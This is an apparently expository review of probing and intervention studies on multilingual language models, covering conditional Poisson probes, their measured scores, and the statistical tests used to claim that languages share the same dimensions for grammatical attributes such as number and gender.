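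The latent-variable probe is trained on sets of dimensions of many sizes, so its conditional Poisson version first draws a size from 1 to 768, each equally likely, and then draws a set of that size. This ensures that training includes small sets, with about 6.5% of the draws having 50 dimensions or fewer.

When all weights are 1, Poisson sampling almost never produces small sets. The average size is 384. The variance of the size is the sum of $p_d(1-p_d)$ over the dimensions, which is 192, so the standard deviation is about 14. A set of 50 would be 24 standard deviations below average. Training can change the weights, but it is more likely to make the sets larger than smaller, since more dimensions usually predict better. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which trains models on random subsets of inputs to explain their predictions, recommends drawing the size uniformly because purely random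 selections nearly always keep about half the inputs.

### Counting sets with a dynamic program

The 11 in 6/11 is the normaliser, the sum of the products over all sets of the chosen size. For sets of 384 of m-BERT's 768 dimensions, that sum has more than $10^{229}$ terms. *Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search* (Meister, Amini and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard way to compute it, a dynamic program that builds the answer from smaller versions of the same problem.

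Let $W(n,k)$ be the sum of products over all sets of $k$ dimensions chosen from the first $n$. Each such set either leaves out dimension $n$ or includes it along with $k-1$ of the earlier ones, so

$$W(n,k) = W(n-1,k) + w_n\, W(n-1,k-1)$$

with $W(n,0) = 1$, and $W(n,k) = 0$ when $k$ is larger than $n$. If all weights are 1, this is Pascal's triangle. With weights 1, 2 and 3 it gives:

| First $n$ dimensions | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
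|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 6 |

The 11 comes from $2 + 3 \times 3$. The last row adds up to 24, the denominator of the Poisson probabilities.

The same table can also be used to draw a set. The procedure runs through the dimensions from last to first and includes dimension $n$ with probability $w_n W(n-1,k-1)/W(n,k)$, where $k$ is the number of places still to fill. For a set of two, it includes dimension 3 with probability $3 \times 3/11 = 9/11$. If it does, one place is left, and it includes dimension 2 with probability $2 \times 1/3 = 2/3$. The probability of drawing dimensions 2 and 3 is therefore $9/11 \times 2/3 = 6/11$, as before.

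For 768 dimensions and every subset size, the table has about 295,000 entries, which a modern computer can handle easily. But the weights change during training, so the table has to be recomputed. The time to compute the entropy also grows with the square of the number of dimensions under conditional Poisson sampling, rather than linearly as under Poisson sampling. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) describes the same trade-off in choosing which data to label: Poisson sampling needs no preparation, while conditional Poisson sampling requires the table before the first draw.

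### Results on random sets of dimensions

Stańczak and colleagues compared the probes on m-BERT vectors for 29 language-attribute pairs: seven attributes each in Arabic and Russian, five each in Finnish and Polish, three in Portuguese and two in English. They trained every probe except the Gaussian one for at most 2,000 epochs, with both elastic-net penalties set to $10^{-5}$. They ended training earlier if performance on a held-out tenth of the training words stopped improving.

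They then drew 100 random sets of each size and gave the same sets to every probe. This removes the ranking from the comparison, so the scores reflect only how well each classifier performs on a given set. The table shows the mean NMI, with accuracy in parentheses.

| Probe | 10 dimensions | 50 | 250 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 (66%) | 0.18 (73%) | 0.54 (86%) | 0.71 (93%) |
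| Poisson | −0.18 (62%) | 0.03 (70%) | 0.53 (86%) | 0.71 (94%) |
| Linear (2019) | −0.28 (51%) | −0.18 (59%) | 0.24 (77%) | 0.78 (95%) |
| Gaussian (2020) | −0.15 (69%) | −1.20 (80%) | −61.70 (88%) | −1,067.08 (87%) |

The conditional Poisson probe was the only one with a positive average at every size. The Poisson version did clearly worse on small sets and about as well on large ones, as expected from the sizes it trains on.

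The linear probe had the best score on the full vector, the only input it was trained on, and the worst accuracy on subsets of up to 250 dimensions. This is partly because its weights depend on each other. In the earlier worked example, zeroing dimension 2 while keeping dimension 1's weight at 5.56 gives an NMI of about 0.23, compared with 0.49 for a classifier trained on dimension 1 alone, although both are right 84.1% of the time. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) explains more generally that a model trained with some inputs zeroed can learn to treat a zero as a missing value, while a model given zeroed inputs only at test time treats them as real measurements.

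### The Gaussian probe's calibration

The Gaussian probe was more accurate than both latent-variable versions on sets of up to 250 dimensions. Its lead over the conditional Poisson probe was largest at 50 dimensions, where it reached seven percentage points. Stańczak and colleagues attribute its good results on small sets to its curved decision boundaries.

The Gaussian probe therefore usually picks the right label, but its probabilities are very inaccurate. For an attribute with two equally common values, an NMI of −1.20 means an average loss of 2.2 bits per word. If the probe labels four words in five correctly with almost no loss, its loss on each mislabeled word is about 11 bits, so it gave the correct value a probability of roughly one in two thousand.

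This happens less often than the averages suggest. The conditional Poisson probe beat the Gaussian probe on NMI in only half of the experiments with 10 dimensions and 58% of those with 50. The standard deviation of the Gaussian scores at 50 dimensions was 2.82, so a minority of very bad cases must account for much of the −1.20 average. But the conditional Poisson probe won 99% of the comparisons at 250 dimensions and all of them at 500.

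Dividing the probe's log-odds by a constant fitted on held-out words is often an easy way to reduce this kind of overconfidence. It makes the probabilities less extreme without changing any labels. Stańczak and colleagues didn't try this, though it would probably have removed most of the very large losses. The NMI comparison therefore shows that the 2020 probe is unsafe to use as published, but not that a Gaussian model must give bad information estimates.

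### Results on greedily chosen sets

An analyst normally wants the best dimensions, not random ones. When each probe chose its own dimensions greedily, the Gaussian and conditional Poisson probes performed about equally well on the smallest sets, with the Gaussian probe slightly ahead in NMI. As the sets grew, the Gaussian probe's NMI fell far below that of both latent-variable probes. The conditional Poisson probe was slightly better than the Poisson probe up to about 20 dimensions, and better than the linear probe at every size.

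Each score in this comparison depends on both a ranking and a classifier, which is the weakness Antverg and Belinkov had pointed out. The experiment with random sets avoids this problem but doesn't test the rankings. Fan and colleagues didn't include the latent-variable probe among their six ranking methods either, so there is much less evidence about the quality of its ranking than about its classifier.

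With greedy selection, the conditional Poisson probe extracted more information about gender in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders, than in Russian and Polish, which have three in this data. The Russian and Polish curves also rose more slowly. Stańczak and colleagues concluded that gender is more dispersed in those languages. They may be right, but a linear classifier may need extra dimensions simply because three values require more boundaries than two. They also compared the selected dimensions across languages, and a larger study of 43 languages soon followed up on this comparison.

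### The cost of sharing weights

Stańczak and colleagues measured how much performance a probe loses by using one set of weights for all subsets. To do this, they trained a new linear probe for each random subset, on six attributes in six different languages. They called this probe the upper bound, but it is an upper bound only for linear classifiers of this kind. The table shows mean NMI.

| Dimensions | Retrained for each set | Conditional Poisson | Gap |
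|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 250 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 768 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

At 50 dimensions, the shared weights recover a little over half of what retrained weights do. The gap is smallest at 500 dimensions and widens again for the full vector, probably because conditional Poisson training draws the full vector only once in 768 samples. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026), which trains networks on random subsets of inputs for a different purpose, guards against this by including all the inputs in 15% of draws and none in 5%.

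The worked example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose training draws dimension 1 alone, dimension 2 alone and the pair equally often. Dimension 1 alone needs a weight of 2, dimension 2 alone needs a weight of 0 because it has no information about number, and the pair needs weights of 5.56 and −4.44. The best compromise is about 2.1 and −0.5. With these weights, the classifier labels 89% of words correctly from the pair, compared with 95% for a classifier trained only on the pair. Dimension 2 still helps, but less than it could, so a greedy search with shared weights will tend to undervalue dimensions whose only use is to cancel noise.

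For linear classifiers, some loss is unavoidable in general. *A primer on linear classification with missing data* (Reyero Lobo, Ayme and colleagues, 2024) proved this for inputs that go missing at random. It assumed equally common values whose vectors are Gaussian with the same covariance, a setting that strongly favours the Gaussian approach. Fitting a separate Gaussian classifier for each pattern of missing inputs is then always optimal. With three or more dimensions, filling the gaps with constants and using one linear classifier is optimal for every choice of averages only if the dimensions are uncorrelated within each value.

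They also proved a result that affects even retrained probes. If the inputs are independent and logistic regression is exactly right for the full vector, then under mild conditions on the inputs, it can't be exactly right after any input with a nonzero weight is removed, because averaging over the missing input changes the shape of the probability curve. The result doesn't give the size of the error, which may often be small.

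Zero is also an arbitrary constant. If singular words average 9 on a dimension and plural words average 11, a zero is more extreme than any real singular word. A linear classifier with one fixed offset can't correct for this when the dimension is present in some sets and absent from others. Stańczak and colleagues passed only the zeroed vector to their classifier. The 2026 conformal study also gives its network a list of which inputs are available. In a linear probe, adding this list would amount to learning a suitable replacement for each missing dimension, and would add only one weight per dimension and class.

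### Deeper probes

The bound works for any classifier that gradient descent can train, including neural networks. A network with hidden layers can respond to the same dimension differently depending on which others are present, so it should lose less by sharing its weights across subsets. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) proves that if training samples every subset with positive probability, the model that minimises the loss gives the true label probabilities for each subset. The model must be flexible enough to represent all these probabilities at once, and a linear classifier is not.

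The measured improvement was modest. Stańczak (2024), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, gives the scores for conditional Poisson probes with no hidden layer, one and two:

| Hidden layers | 10 dimensions | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| One | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
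| Two | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

These scores are averages over selected language-attribute pairs, probably the same six as in the retraining experiment, since the linear scores are very close. If so, one hidden layer closes about a third of the gap to retraining at 50 dimensions and most of it at 250. The second layer adds almost nothing. A deeper probe may also memorise more words, and the study did not measure selectivity.

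### Which probe for which job

Retraining took hours, while the Poisson, Gaussian and linear probes took minutes or seconds. Stańczak and colleagues did not report a time for the conditional Poisson probe. Retraining still makes sense for a few attributes when the information estimates must be as tight as possible, or to check a few subsets that a faster probe has already selected.

The latent-variable probe takes longer to fit than the Gaussian probe, which needs only one pass over the data, but its greedy search takes far less computation. Adding a dimension to a set adds one product to each value's score, so the search can reuse the scores from the previous round. For English tense, choosing 50 dimensions this way takes about 150 million multiplications, compared with roughly 130 billion for the Gaussian probe. The linear version also has fewer than 800 weights per value, while the Gaussian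 probe has nearly 300,000 parameters, so the linear version is safer for values with only a few hundred words.

For small sets, up to about ten dimensions, the Gaussian probe remains a good choice, especially for an analyst who cares about correct labels or wants to inspect the averages and spreads the probe uses to assign them. For information estimates on larger sets, the conditional Poisson probe is the best of the fast options. If the question is only whether the full vector encodes an attribute, ordinary logistic regression does better than any of these probes.

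Stańczak and colleagues recommended the Poisson version for large studies because it takes less computation, and later work followed that advice. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, used it to select 50 dimensions for each attribute in 43 languages. Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, did the same with BLOOM, a multilingual text-generation model. The BLOOM sizes they studied have vectors of up to 2,048 dimensions.

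The probe performed poorly on random sets of 50 dimensions from the six attributes, with an NMI of 0.11 for the Poisson version and 0.21 for conditional Poisson, compared with 0.36 with retraining. Poisson training also rarely produces sets with a single dimension, which is where a greedy search starts. The greedy results suggest that the damage is limited, since the two versions differed only slightly. Studies that compare languages need the probe to pick the same dimensions on the same basis in each language, which is less demanding than estimating information tightly.

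## The 2022 study of shared dimensions across 43 languages

The first evidence that languages share dimensions came from small comparisons in papers that were mainly about the probes. When Stańczak and colleagues introduced the latent-variable probe, they also compared the first 30 m-BERT dimensions it selected in each language. For number, they found significant overlap among Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic. They also found some for gender, and a particularly strong effect between Russian and Polish, whose dimensions for case overlapped too. Two random sets of 30 dimensions share 1.2 on average. The number comparison covered six languages, or 15 pairs, and a pair must share at least six dimensions to meet the strictest significance threshold.

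Antverg and Belinkov had already found a much larger overlap in layer 7 of m-BERT. Under the mean-difference ranking, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 dimensions for number, compared with 13 expected by chance. The overlaps were smaller under the weight-based ranking, and there was almost no overlap under the Gaussian ranking. They wrote that the Gaussian ranking "rarely shows consistency" across languages and suggested this may be a weakness of the method.

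### Why the ranking changes the answer

All three rankings used vectors from the same layer of the same model, so the amount of overlap depends partly on the ranking method. A greedy search tends to skip near-copies of dimensions it already has. If two languages encoded number in exactly the same way, in 50 groups of five nearly identical dimensions, a greedy search for 50 dimensions would take about one from each group, and which one would depend on chance variation in the data. The two languages would share only about 10 of their 50 selected dimensions. Low overlap under a greedy ranking is therefore weak evidence that two languages encode an attribute differently.

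The mean-difference ranking would put whole groups of near-copies at the top in both languages, which is an advantage here. But it does not adjust for scale, so a dimension with an unusually wide range of values can rank high for any attribute in any language. These models have a few such outlier dimensions, and some of the 70 dimensions that Spanish and French share could be among them.

The latent-variable probe also searches greedily, but it found overlap where the Gaussian probe found almost none. One likely reason is that its shared weights underestimate the usefulness of dimensions that only cancel noise, so it relies more on what each dimension predicts by itself. The comparisons also differed in layer and set size, so the choice of probe may not fully explain the difference. A count of shared dimensions depends on both the model and the selection method.

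### The design of the larger study

In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They wanted to explain how multilingual models transfer skills between languages without training on labeled translations. A common explanation was that related languages share word pieces. The researchers proposed that the models also align grammatical markers that have the same function, and encode them in the same dimensions, even when the languages share no vocabulary.

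Stańczak and colleagues report covering 43 languages, although their appendix lists 42, of which 32 are Indo-European. They tested 14 categories, including part of speech, in the last layer of m-BERT and XLM-R-base, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, and of XLM-R-large, whose vectors have 1,024. For each language and category, they trained the Poisson version of the latent-variable probe and searched greedily for the best 50 dimensions. They then counted how many of these dimensions each pair of languages shared.

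The 2022 study divided its data by lemma, the dictionary form of a word, so "walk", "walks" and "walked" all went into the same part. This prevents a probe from doing well on the test words by memorising them, which was possible in the 2020 study. The 2022 study also dropped any lemma with fewer than 20 occurrences in its part of the data, so the results mostly describe common words.

The 2022 study's greedy search scored dimensions on the test words, whereas the 2020 study and the latent-variable paper used validation words and kept the test words for a final check. This left the 2022 study with no unseen words for measuring how informative the chosen dimensions are. Using the test words probably doesn't inflate the overlap between languages. The chance patterns in a Finnish test set have little to do with those in a Spanish one, so fitting them should make the two selections less alike.

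### How much overlap chance produces

Two random sets of 50 out of 768 dimensions share

$$\frac{50 \times 50}{768} \approx 3.3$$

dimensions on average. The study found about 10, or 20% of each set.

To judge individual pairs of languages, Stańczak and colleagues used a permutation test, which estimates how often random sets would share at least as many dimensions as the two languages do. Simulation isn't strictly necessary here, because the probability has an exact formula. If $X$ is the number of shared dimensions and $d$ is the length of the vector, then

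$$P(X \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{50} \frac{\binom{50}{j}\binom{d-50}{50-j}}{\binom{d}{50}}$$

| Shared dimensions | Probability with 768 dimensions | Probability with 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 1 in 85 | 1 in 490 |
| 9 or more | 1 in 310 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 11 or more | 1 in 6,200 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 12 or more | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 690,000 |

Two random sets of dimensions in m-BERT share at least seven 3.7% of the time, so a pair of languages with that much overlap would pass a 5% significance threshold. The study compared 37 languages on number, which makes 666 pairs, so random sets would produce about 24 false positives at that threshold.

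The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against this. It sorts the pairs from least to most probable under chance. To count as significant, the first pair must have a probability below 0.05/666, or about 1 in 13,300. If it does, the second must be below 0.05/665, and so on. The procedure stops at the first pair that fails, and that pair and all later ones count as not significant. This keeps the risk of any false positive in the whole list to at most 5%.

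The average overlap of 10 dimensions has a probability of 1 in 1,300, which is ten times too high to meet the first threshold. To meet it for grammatical number in m-BERT or XLM-R-base, a pair of languages needs 12 shared dimensions. The threshold loosens slightly as pairs pass, but 11 shared dimensions still narrowly miss it after half the pairs have passed. In XLM-R-large, 10 are just enough, because random sets of dimensions overlap less when the vector is longer.

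This test is strict, and many pairs that fail it probably share more dimensions than chance would produce. A pair with 10 dimensions in common has three times the expected overlap but is still not significant. The share of significant pairs is therefore a poor measure of how many pairs have any real overlap. It is better suited to comparing attributes, though the number of shared dimensions needed for significance varies. If the correction runs separately for each category, as the counts of comparisons suggest, a category with only three pairs needs eight.

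### Strong for number, weak for mood

The table gives the percentage of language pairs with significant overlap. Comparison is the contrast between forms such as "big", "bigger" and "biggest".

| Category | Pairs | m-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 861 | 4 | 27 | 70 |
| Number | 666 | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Gender | 378 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
| Tense | 325 | 8 | 23 | 12 |
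| Case | 300 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Person | 276 | 8 | 25 | 13 |
| Aspect | 153 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Mood | 105 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Animacy | 28 | 14 | 57 | 32 |
| Comparison | 10 | 20 | 90 | 50 |

Number is the only category with substantial overlap in all three models and across many languages. For case, fewer than one in five language pairs pass in any model, and for mood, none pass in m-BERT. The title *Same Neurons, Different Languages* therefore describes number much better than it describes most other grammatical categories.

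Stańczak and colleagues name comparison, polarity and number as the categories with the most pronounced overlap. Polarity, the contrast between affirmative and negative forms, had significant overlap in one of three pairs in m-BERT and XLM-R-large and in two of three in XLM-R-base. Comparison has ten pairs from five languages. The requirement for significance is also lower for these two categories than for number, so their high percentages deserve less weight.

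The pairs are not independent either. Each of the 37 languages tested for number contributes one set of 50 dimensions, which is used in 36 comparisons, so one poorly chosen set can make 36 pairs fail. The correction remains valid when tests depend on each other like this, but 666 pairs provide much less information than 666 separate experiments would.

### Related languages, training text and the number of values

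In XLM-R-base, languages tended to share more dimensions with others of the same genus (a group of closely related languages within a family, such as Baltic) than with languages outside it. Except for polarity, overlap also tended to rise with syntactic similarity, which Stańczak and colleagues took from a database of language features. The correlation was strongest for animacy, which is almost exclusive to Slavic languages in this sample, so that result may reflect the choice of languages more than syntax.

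*Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) also found an effect of relatedness in other models. Arabic shared more units with Hebrew, which belongs to the same language family, than with Swahili, which is from a different family.

A language's average overlap was also very highly correlated with the amount of text in that language in the model's training data. Stańczak and colleagues thought that more text produces better representations, which the model shares more between languages. This is plausible, but there are other possible causes. Many of the languages with the most text are European ones with close relatives in the sample. They also tend to have larger treebanks, and a probe trained on more labelled words selects fewer dimensions by chance. That would raise the overlap even if the model treated every language the same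 way.

The more values an attribute had in a language, the lower its average overlap usually was, with number and person as the main exceptions. Stańczak and colleagues concluded that larger inventories of values are harder to align. They are also harder to probe because each value has fewer training words, and labels such as the dative may not mean the same thing in different treebanks. The low overlap for case could therefore mean either that the models encode case separately in each language or that the method has trouble finding the shared dimensions.

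### Number agreement in five languages

De Varda and Marelli (2023) provide a good check on these counts in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, which uses different data and a different way of choosing dimensions. For English, German, French, Russian and Hebrew, they trained classifiers on the vectors of verbs to tell correct sentences, such as "The author smiles", from incorrect ones, such as "The author smile". In a second version, a long phrase separates the verb from its subject: "The author knows many different foreign languages and likes to watch television shows." The classifier has to detect whether the verb agrees with its subject, not just whether the verb is plural.

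De Varda and Marelli found that agreement was easiest to predict from layer 8 or 9 in m-BERT, depending on the distance between subject and verb, and from layer 7 in XLM-R-base. They then ranked the dimensions in that layer in two ways and compared the top 100 across languages. The table gives the average number shared by two languages, with some averages calculated from the ratios to chance that they reported. Two random sets of 100 would share 13 on average.

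| Model and ranking | Verb next to subject | Verb far from subject |
|---|---|---|
| m-BERT, weight-based | 25 | 28 |
| m-BERT, mean-difference | 36 | 43 |
| XLM-R-base, weight-based | 29 | 43 |
| XLM-R-base, mean-difference | 24 | 57 |

Every average is well above chance. English and French shared the most dimensions in m-BERT when the verb was next to its subject, with 39 under the weight-based ranking. Under the same ranking, three or four dimensions in m-BERT and six or ten in XLM-R were in the top 100 for all five languages, compared with 0.03 expected by chance. XLM-R usually had more overlap than m-BERT, as in the 43-language study, but m-BERT had more in one of the four comparisons.

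Under the weight-based ranking, only four of 104 language combinations failed to reach significance, and all four included Hebrew. De Varda and Marelli point out that Hebrew is the only one of the five languages outside the Indo-European family, and that it marks grammar partly by changing vowels inside a root. The classifiers also did relatively poorly on Hebrew, especially in XLM-R, so noisier rankings could be part of the reason.

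Sentences with longer distances gave more overlap. De Varda and Marelli attribute this to the more complex representations such sentences require. They had used more training sentences for the longer distances, but the difference remained when they repeated the analysis with equal amounts of data.

Their study also suggests that some earlier layers are better than the last for detecting sharing. The correlation between languages' full sets of classifier weights was highest in layers 7 and 8 and fell towards the end of the network. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* likewise recommends middle layers over final ones for measuring how similar languages are, because units in the final layers are more involved in producing output. The 43-language study used only the last layer, so it may well have underestimated the overlap.

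### Whether larger models share less

Stańczak and colleagues found more shared dimensions in XLM-R-base than in XLM-R-large and concluded that overlap decreases in larger models. They proposed that this is due to compression, since a small model has to reuse the same dimensions for many languages, while a large one has room for separate ones. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025), which found that two languages share about a sixth of the 500 units most selective for a concept, also interprets sharing as a sign of compression.

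The evidence for an effect of model size is mixed. The share of significant pairs falls from base to large in 11 of the 14 categories. It rises for number, from 51% to 74%, and for part of speech, from 27% to 70%. Possession, with a single pair, stays at zero. Number and part of speech account for 1,527 of the study's 3,196 pairs, so the overall trend depends on whether one averages over categories or over pairs.

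| Way of averaging | m-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs together | 14% | 30% | 42% |
| All pairs except number and part of speech | 9% | 23% | 14% |
| Each of the 14 categories counted equally | 13% | 32% | 25% |

Pooling all pairs gives the opposite of the claimed result. Weighting each category equally supports the claim, but it gives the one pair for possession as much influence as the 861 pairs for part of speech combined.

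XLM-R-large has longer vectors than XLM-R-base, so a pair needs one or two fewer shared dimensions to be significant. The average overlap is close to this threshold, so a difference of two could change whether many pairs are significant. This may explain part of the rise for number and part of speech. The lower threshold also makes the decline in the other categories more convincing, because the share of significant pairs fell despite it.

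Raw counts are biased in the other direction, because chance overlap falls from 3.3 to 2.4 dimensions when the vector grows from 768 to 1,024. A larger model will therefore appear to share slightly less even if nothing else changes. The study also has only one pair of models that differ mainly in size. It supports, at most, the conclusion that the larger XLM-R shares less for most grammatical categories and more for the two with the most data.

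### The missing comparison between attributes

The study's main claim is that languages use the same dimensions for the same attribute. Its significance test compares the observed overlap with that of random sets of dimensions, a much easier standard to meet than the claim requires. Two languages would also pass if the probe tended to select the same dimensions for every attribute.

Suppose that 250 of the 768 dimensions are generally easier for a probe to use, perhaps because they vary more or contain less noise. For every language and attribute, the search picks 50 of these 250 at random. Any two sets then share

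$$\frac{50 \times 50}{250} = 10$$

dimensions on average, the same as the study's average. About 27% of pairs would share 12 or more, which is close to the 30% of pairs that were significant in XLM-R-base. Yet in this example no dimension has any special connection to number or tense.

A general pool of useful dimensions does not, on its own, obviously explain why number overlaps in half of the language pairs and mood in hardly any, or why related languages share more dimensions. But number could overlap more often because it is easier to probe than mood, so the search makes fewer accidental choices. Related languages could share more because the model's generally useful dimensions are more alike in those languages.

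Antverg and Belinkov also found direct evidence of general overlap when they compared sets of dimensions across both attributes and languages, using the mean-difference ranking in layer 7. In XLM-R, every combination of attribute and language overlapped with every other at least as much as chance would predict, and usually more, so dimensions for tense in one language tended to reappear among those for gender in another. In m-BERT, some combinations fell below chance. Antverg and Belinkov suggested that some XLM-R dimensions encode several attributes at once. The 43-language study found more sharing in XLM-R-base than in m-BERT, and such general dimensions could explain part of the difference.

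The solution is to compare the overlap for the same attribute with the overlap for different attributes. If Spanish and French shared 15 dimensions for number, but Spanish number and French tense shared only four, that would be strong evidence for a common encoding of number. If both pairs shared 15, the overlap would not be evidence of anything specific to number. The comparison would require no new probes, because the study already has a set of 50 dimensions for each attribute in each language. One could shuffle the attribute labels among a language's sets and check how often the shuffled sets overlap as much as the real ones.

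*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identified units linked to social biases in three recent models, once for each language and once for each kind of bias, such as gender or nationality. Overlap between kinds of bias ranged from 11.4% to 80.8% and was noticeably higher than overlap between languages. Chinese and English, a pair that stood out for its higher overlap, shared 30.6% in a Llama model and 16.8% in an Olmo model. Comparing languages with random sets would not have shown how general many of these units are.

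Nobody has added such a comparison to the 43-language study itself. Stańczak reprinted the study in her thesis with the same table and test. Later papers often cite its result without this qualification. For example, *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) lists the study among the work demonstrating significant overlap of syntactic neurons across languages.

Even the comparison between attributes would need some care, because attributes are linked in real words. A Russian noun ending marks case and number together, and only verbs have tense in most of these languages, so some dimensions could be useful for several attributes for grammatical reasons. Random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, would give a cleaner baseline. One could select 50 dimensions for them in each language and count the overlap. Any overlap beyond chance would come from the model's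 general structure or the selection method, since the labels have no grammar in common.

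## Interventions and training checkpoints as tests of the shared dimensions

Even a well-established overlap would not show that a model uses the dimensions its languages share, or that sharing them enables the transfer of skills between languages that the 43-language study set out to explain. To find out what models use, researchers have changed single dimensions and measured the effect on the model's predictions. To study transfer, they have tracked the overlap through training and edited or retrained units linked to particular languages.

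### Giving one dimension its plural value

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, tested agreement between subject and verb. In one of their examples, the model has to fill the blank in "The doctor near the cars ___ it" with "observes" or "observe". Write $u$ for this sentence and

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{observe} \mid u)}{p(\text{observes} \mid u)}$$

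for the model's preference for the plural verb. The subject is singular, so a model that handles agreement correctly gives a ratio below 1. With "doctors" as the subject, the ratio should be above 1.

The intervention starts by running the model on the plural sentence, $u'$, and recording the value of one dimension $z$. It then runs the model on the singular sentence with $z$ set to the recorded value, and changes nothing else directly. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the average relative change in the ratio:

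$$\mathrm{NIE}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y\big(u;\ z \leftarrow z(u')\big)}{y(u)} - 1\right]$$

Suppose the model gives "observes" a probability of 0.6 and "observe" 0.2, for a ratio of 1/3. If changing $z$ moves these to 0.5 and 0.25, the ratio becomes 1/2 and the effect is 0.5. An effect near zero means the dimension hardly influences the choice by itself. The new value is one the model produces for a real sentence, which is an advantage over zeroing a dimension and over the very large shifts that Antverg and Belinkov used.

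Mueller and colleagues ran the test on m-BERT and on XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts text from left to right. In their sentences, the verb either came right after the subject or was separated from it by a prepositional phrase or relative clause. They translated the English sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and used up to 200 per construction. They considered the dimensions of every layer, 9,984 in m-BERT and 25,600 in XGLM. For each language and construction, they listed the 30 dimensions with the largest effects, then counted how many dimensions pairs of lists had in common. They reported the cross-lingual counts for English paired with French, German and Dutch.

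### More sharing in XGLM than in m-BERT

The overlap between languages was significant for every construction in XGLM, but most overlaps in m-BERT were not significant. The exceptions came from comparing sentences with a prepositional phrase to other sentences that separate the subject from the verb. In both models, two languages shared far fewer units than two constructions within one language did. Mueller and colleagues concluded that most agreement units are specific to one language, even in XGLM.

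Very few shared units are needed for statistical significance here. Two random sets of 30 units from m-BERT share at least one unit 8.6% of the time. The same formula gives 3.5% for XGLM, which has more units. At a 5% threshold for a single comparison, one shared unit would be enough in XGLM, while m-BERT would need two. This could explain some of the difference between the models, although the overlap was also generally larger in XGLM.

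In XGLM, languages shared no more units for the same construction than for different ones. The shared units might therefore respond to agreement in general, or they might just be influential units that would turn up in any task. Mueller and colleagues checked this in English by finding the units that affect familiar word pairs such as "police officer" and plausible descriptions such as "red apple". Almost none of these units were among the agreement units, which favours the first explanation, though only for English. The 43-language study includes no such comparison between different properties.

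### How far this contradicts the probing results

Probing for number identifies dimensions that predict a word's own label, while the intervention identifies units that influence the verb. A dimension can mark "doctors" as plural without affecting the verb that follows. This difference in task can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because de Varda and Marelli probed agreement itself in m-BERT and found that two languages shared about 25 to 43 of their top 100 dimensions. They still concluded that the contribution of a small set of shared units to agreement is "not decisive", which fits the intervention result.

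Searching all the layers could raise or lower the count. De Varda and Marelli kept to one layer because models tend to process agreement in the same layers across languages, and this raises the overlap above that of random draws from the whole network. By that reasoning, m-BERT failed a fairly easy test. But each layer of m-BERT adds its output to the vector it receives, so dimension 300 in layer 8 is closely related to dimension 300 in layer 9. Mueller and colleagues counted these as different units, so their count would miss the connection if m-BERT relied most on the first for English and the second for French.

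Changing one unit at a time also underestimates information that several units carry together. If five dimensions all mark the subject's number, changing one leaves four with the original value, and the prediction may barely move. Small differences then determine which of the five reaches the top 30. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the English nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, the top units for a given construction changed noticeably, especially in m-BERT. A comparison between English and French changes all the words as well as the language, so the overlap there should be even smaller.

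In m-BERT, changing the subject of a simple sentence from singular to plural had almost no effect on the model's overall preference between the verb forms. But changing only the strongest units produced an effect of about 340, meaning that the ratio grew more than 300-fold. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to many other units that weakly favour the wrong form and cancel out the strong ones. They may be right, but the large effect comes from a mixture of singular and plural values that ordinary sentences probably never produce. The overall preference is also so weak that it is hard to say which units m-BERT uses for it.

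XLM-R was left out because its tokenizer splits too many nouns and verbs into pieces, and the method needs each to be a single piece. XLM-R had more overlap than m-BERT in most of the probing results, so the intervention wasn't tested on the model with the stronger evidence of sharing. The choice of languages strengthens the negative result, because English, German and Dutch are similar enough that they should be among the most likely to share units. The experiment is good evidence that m-BERT doesn't rely on a few shared dimensions for agreement. It is only weak evidence against a more spread-out shared encoding, and it has no bearing on case or tense.

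### Interventions in newer models

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested larger groups of units in seven models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English, they selected the 1% of units whose activation size differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. Setting these units to zero lowered the models' accuracy in preferring the correct sentence by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Each model's average drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma 3 4B.

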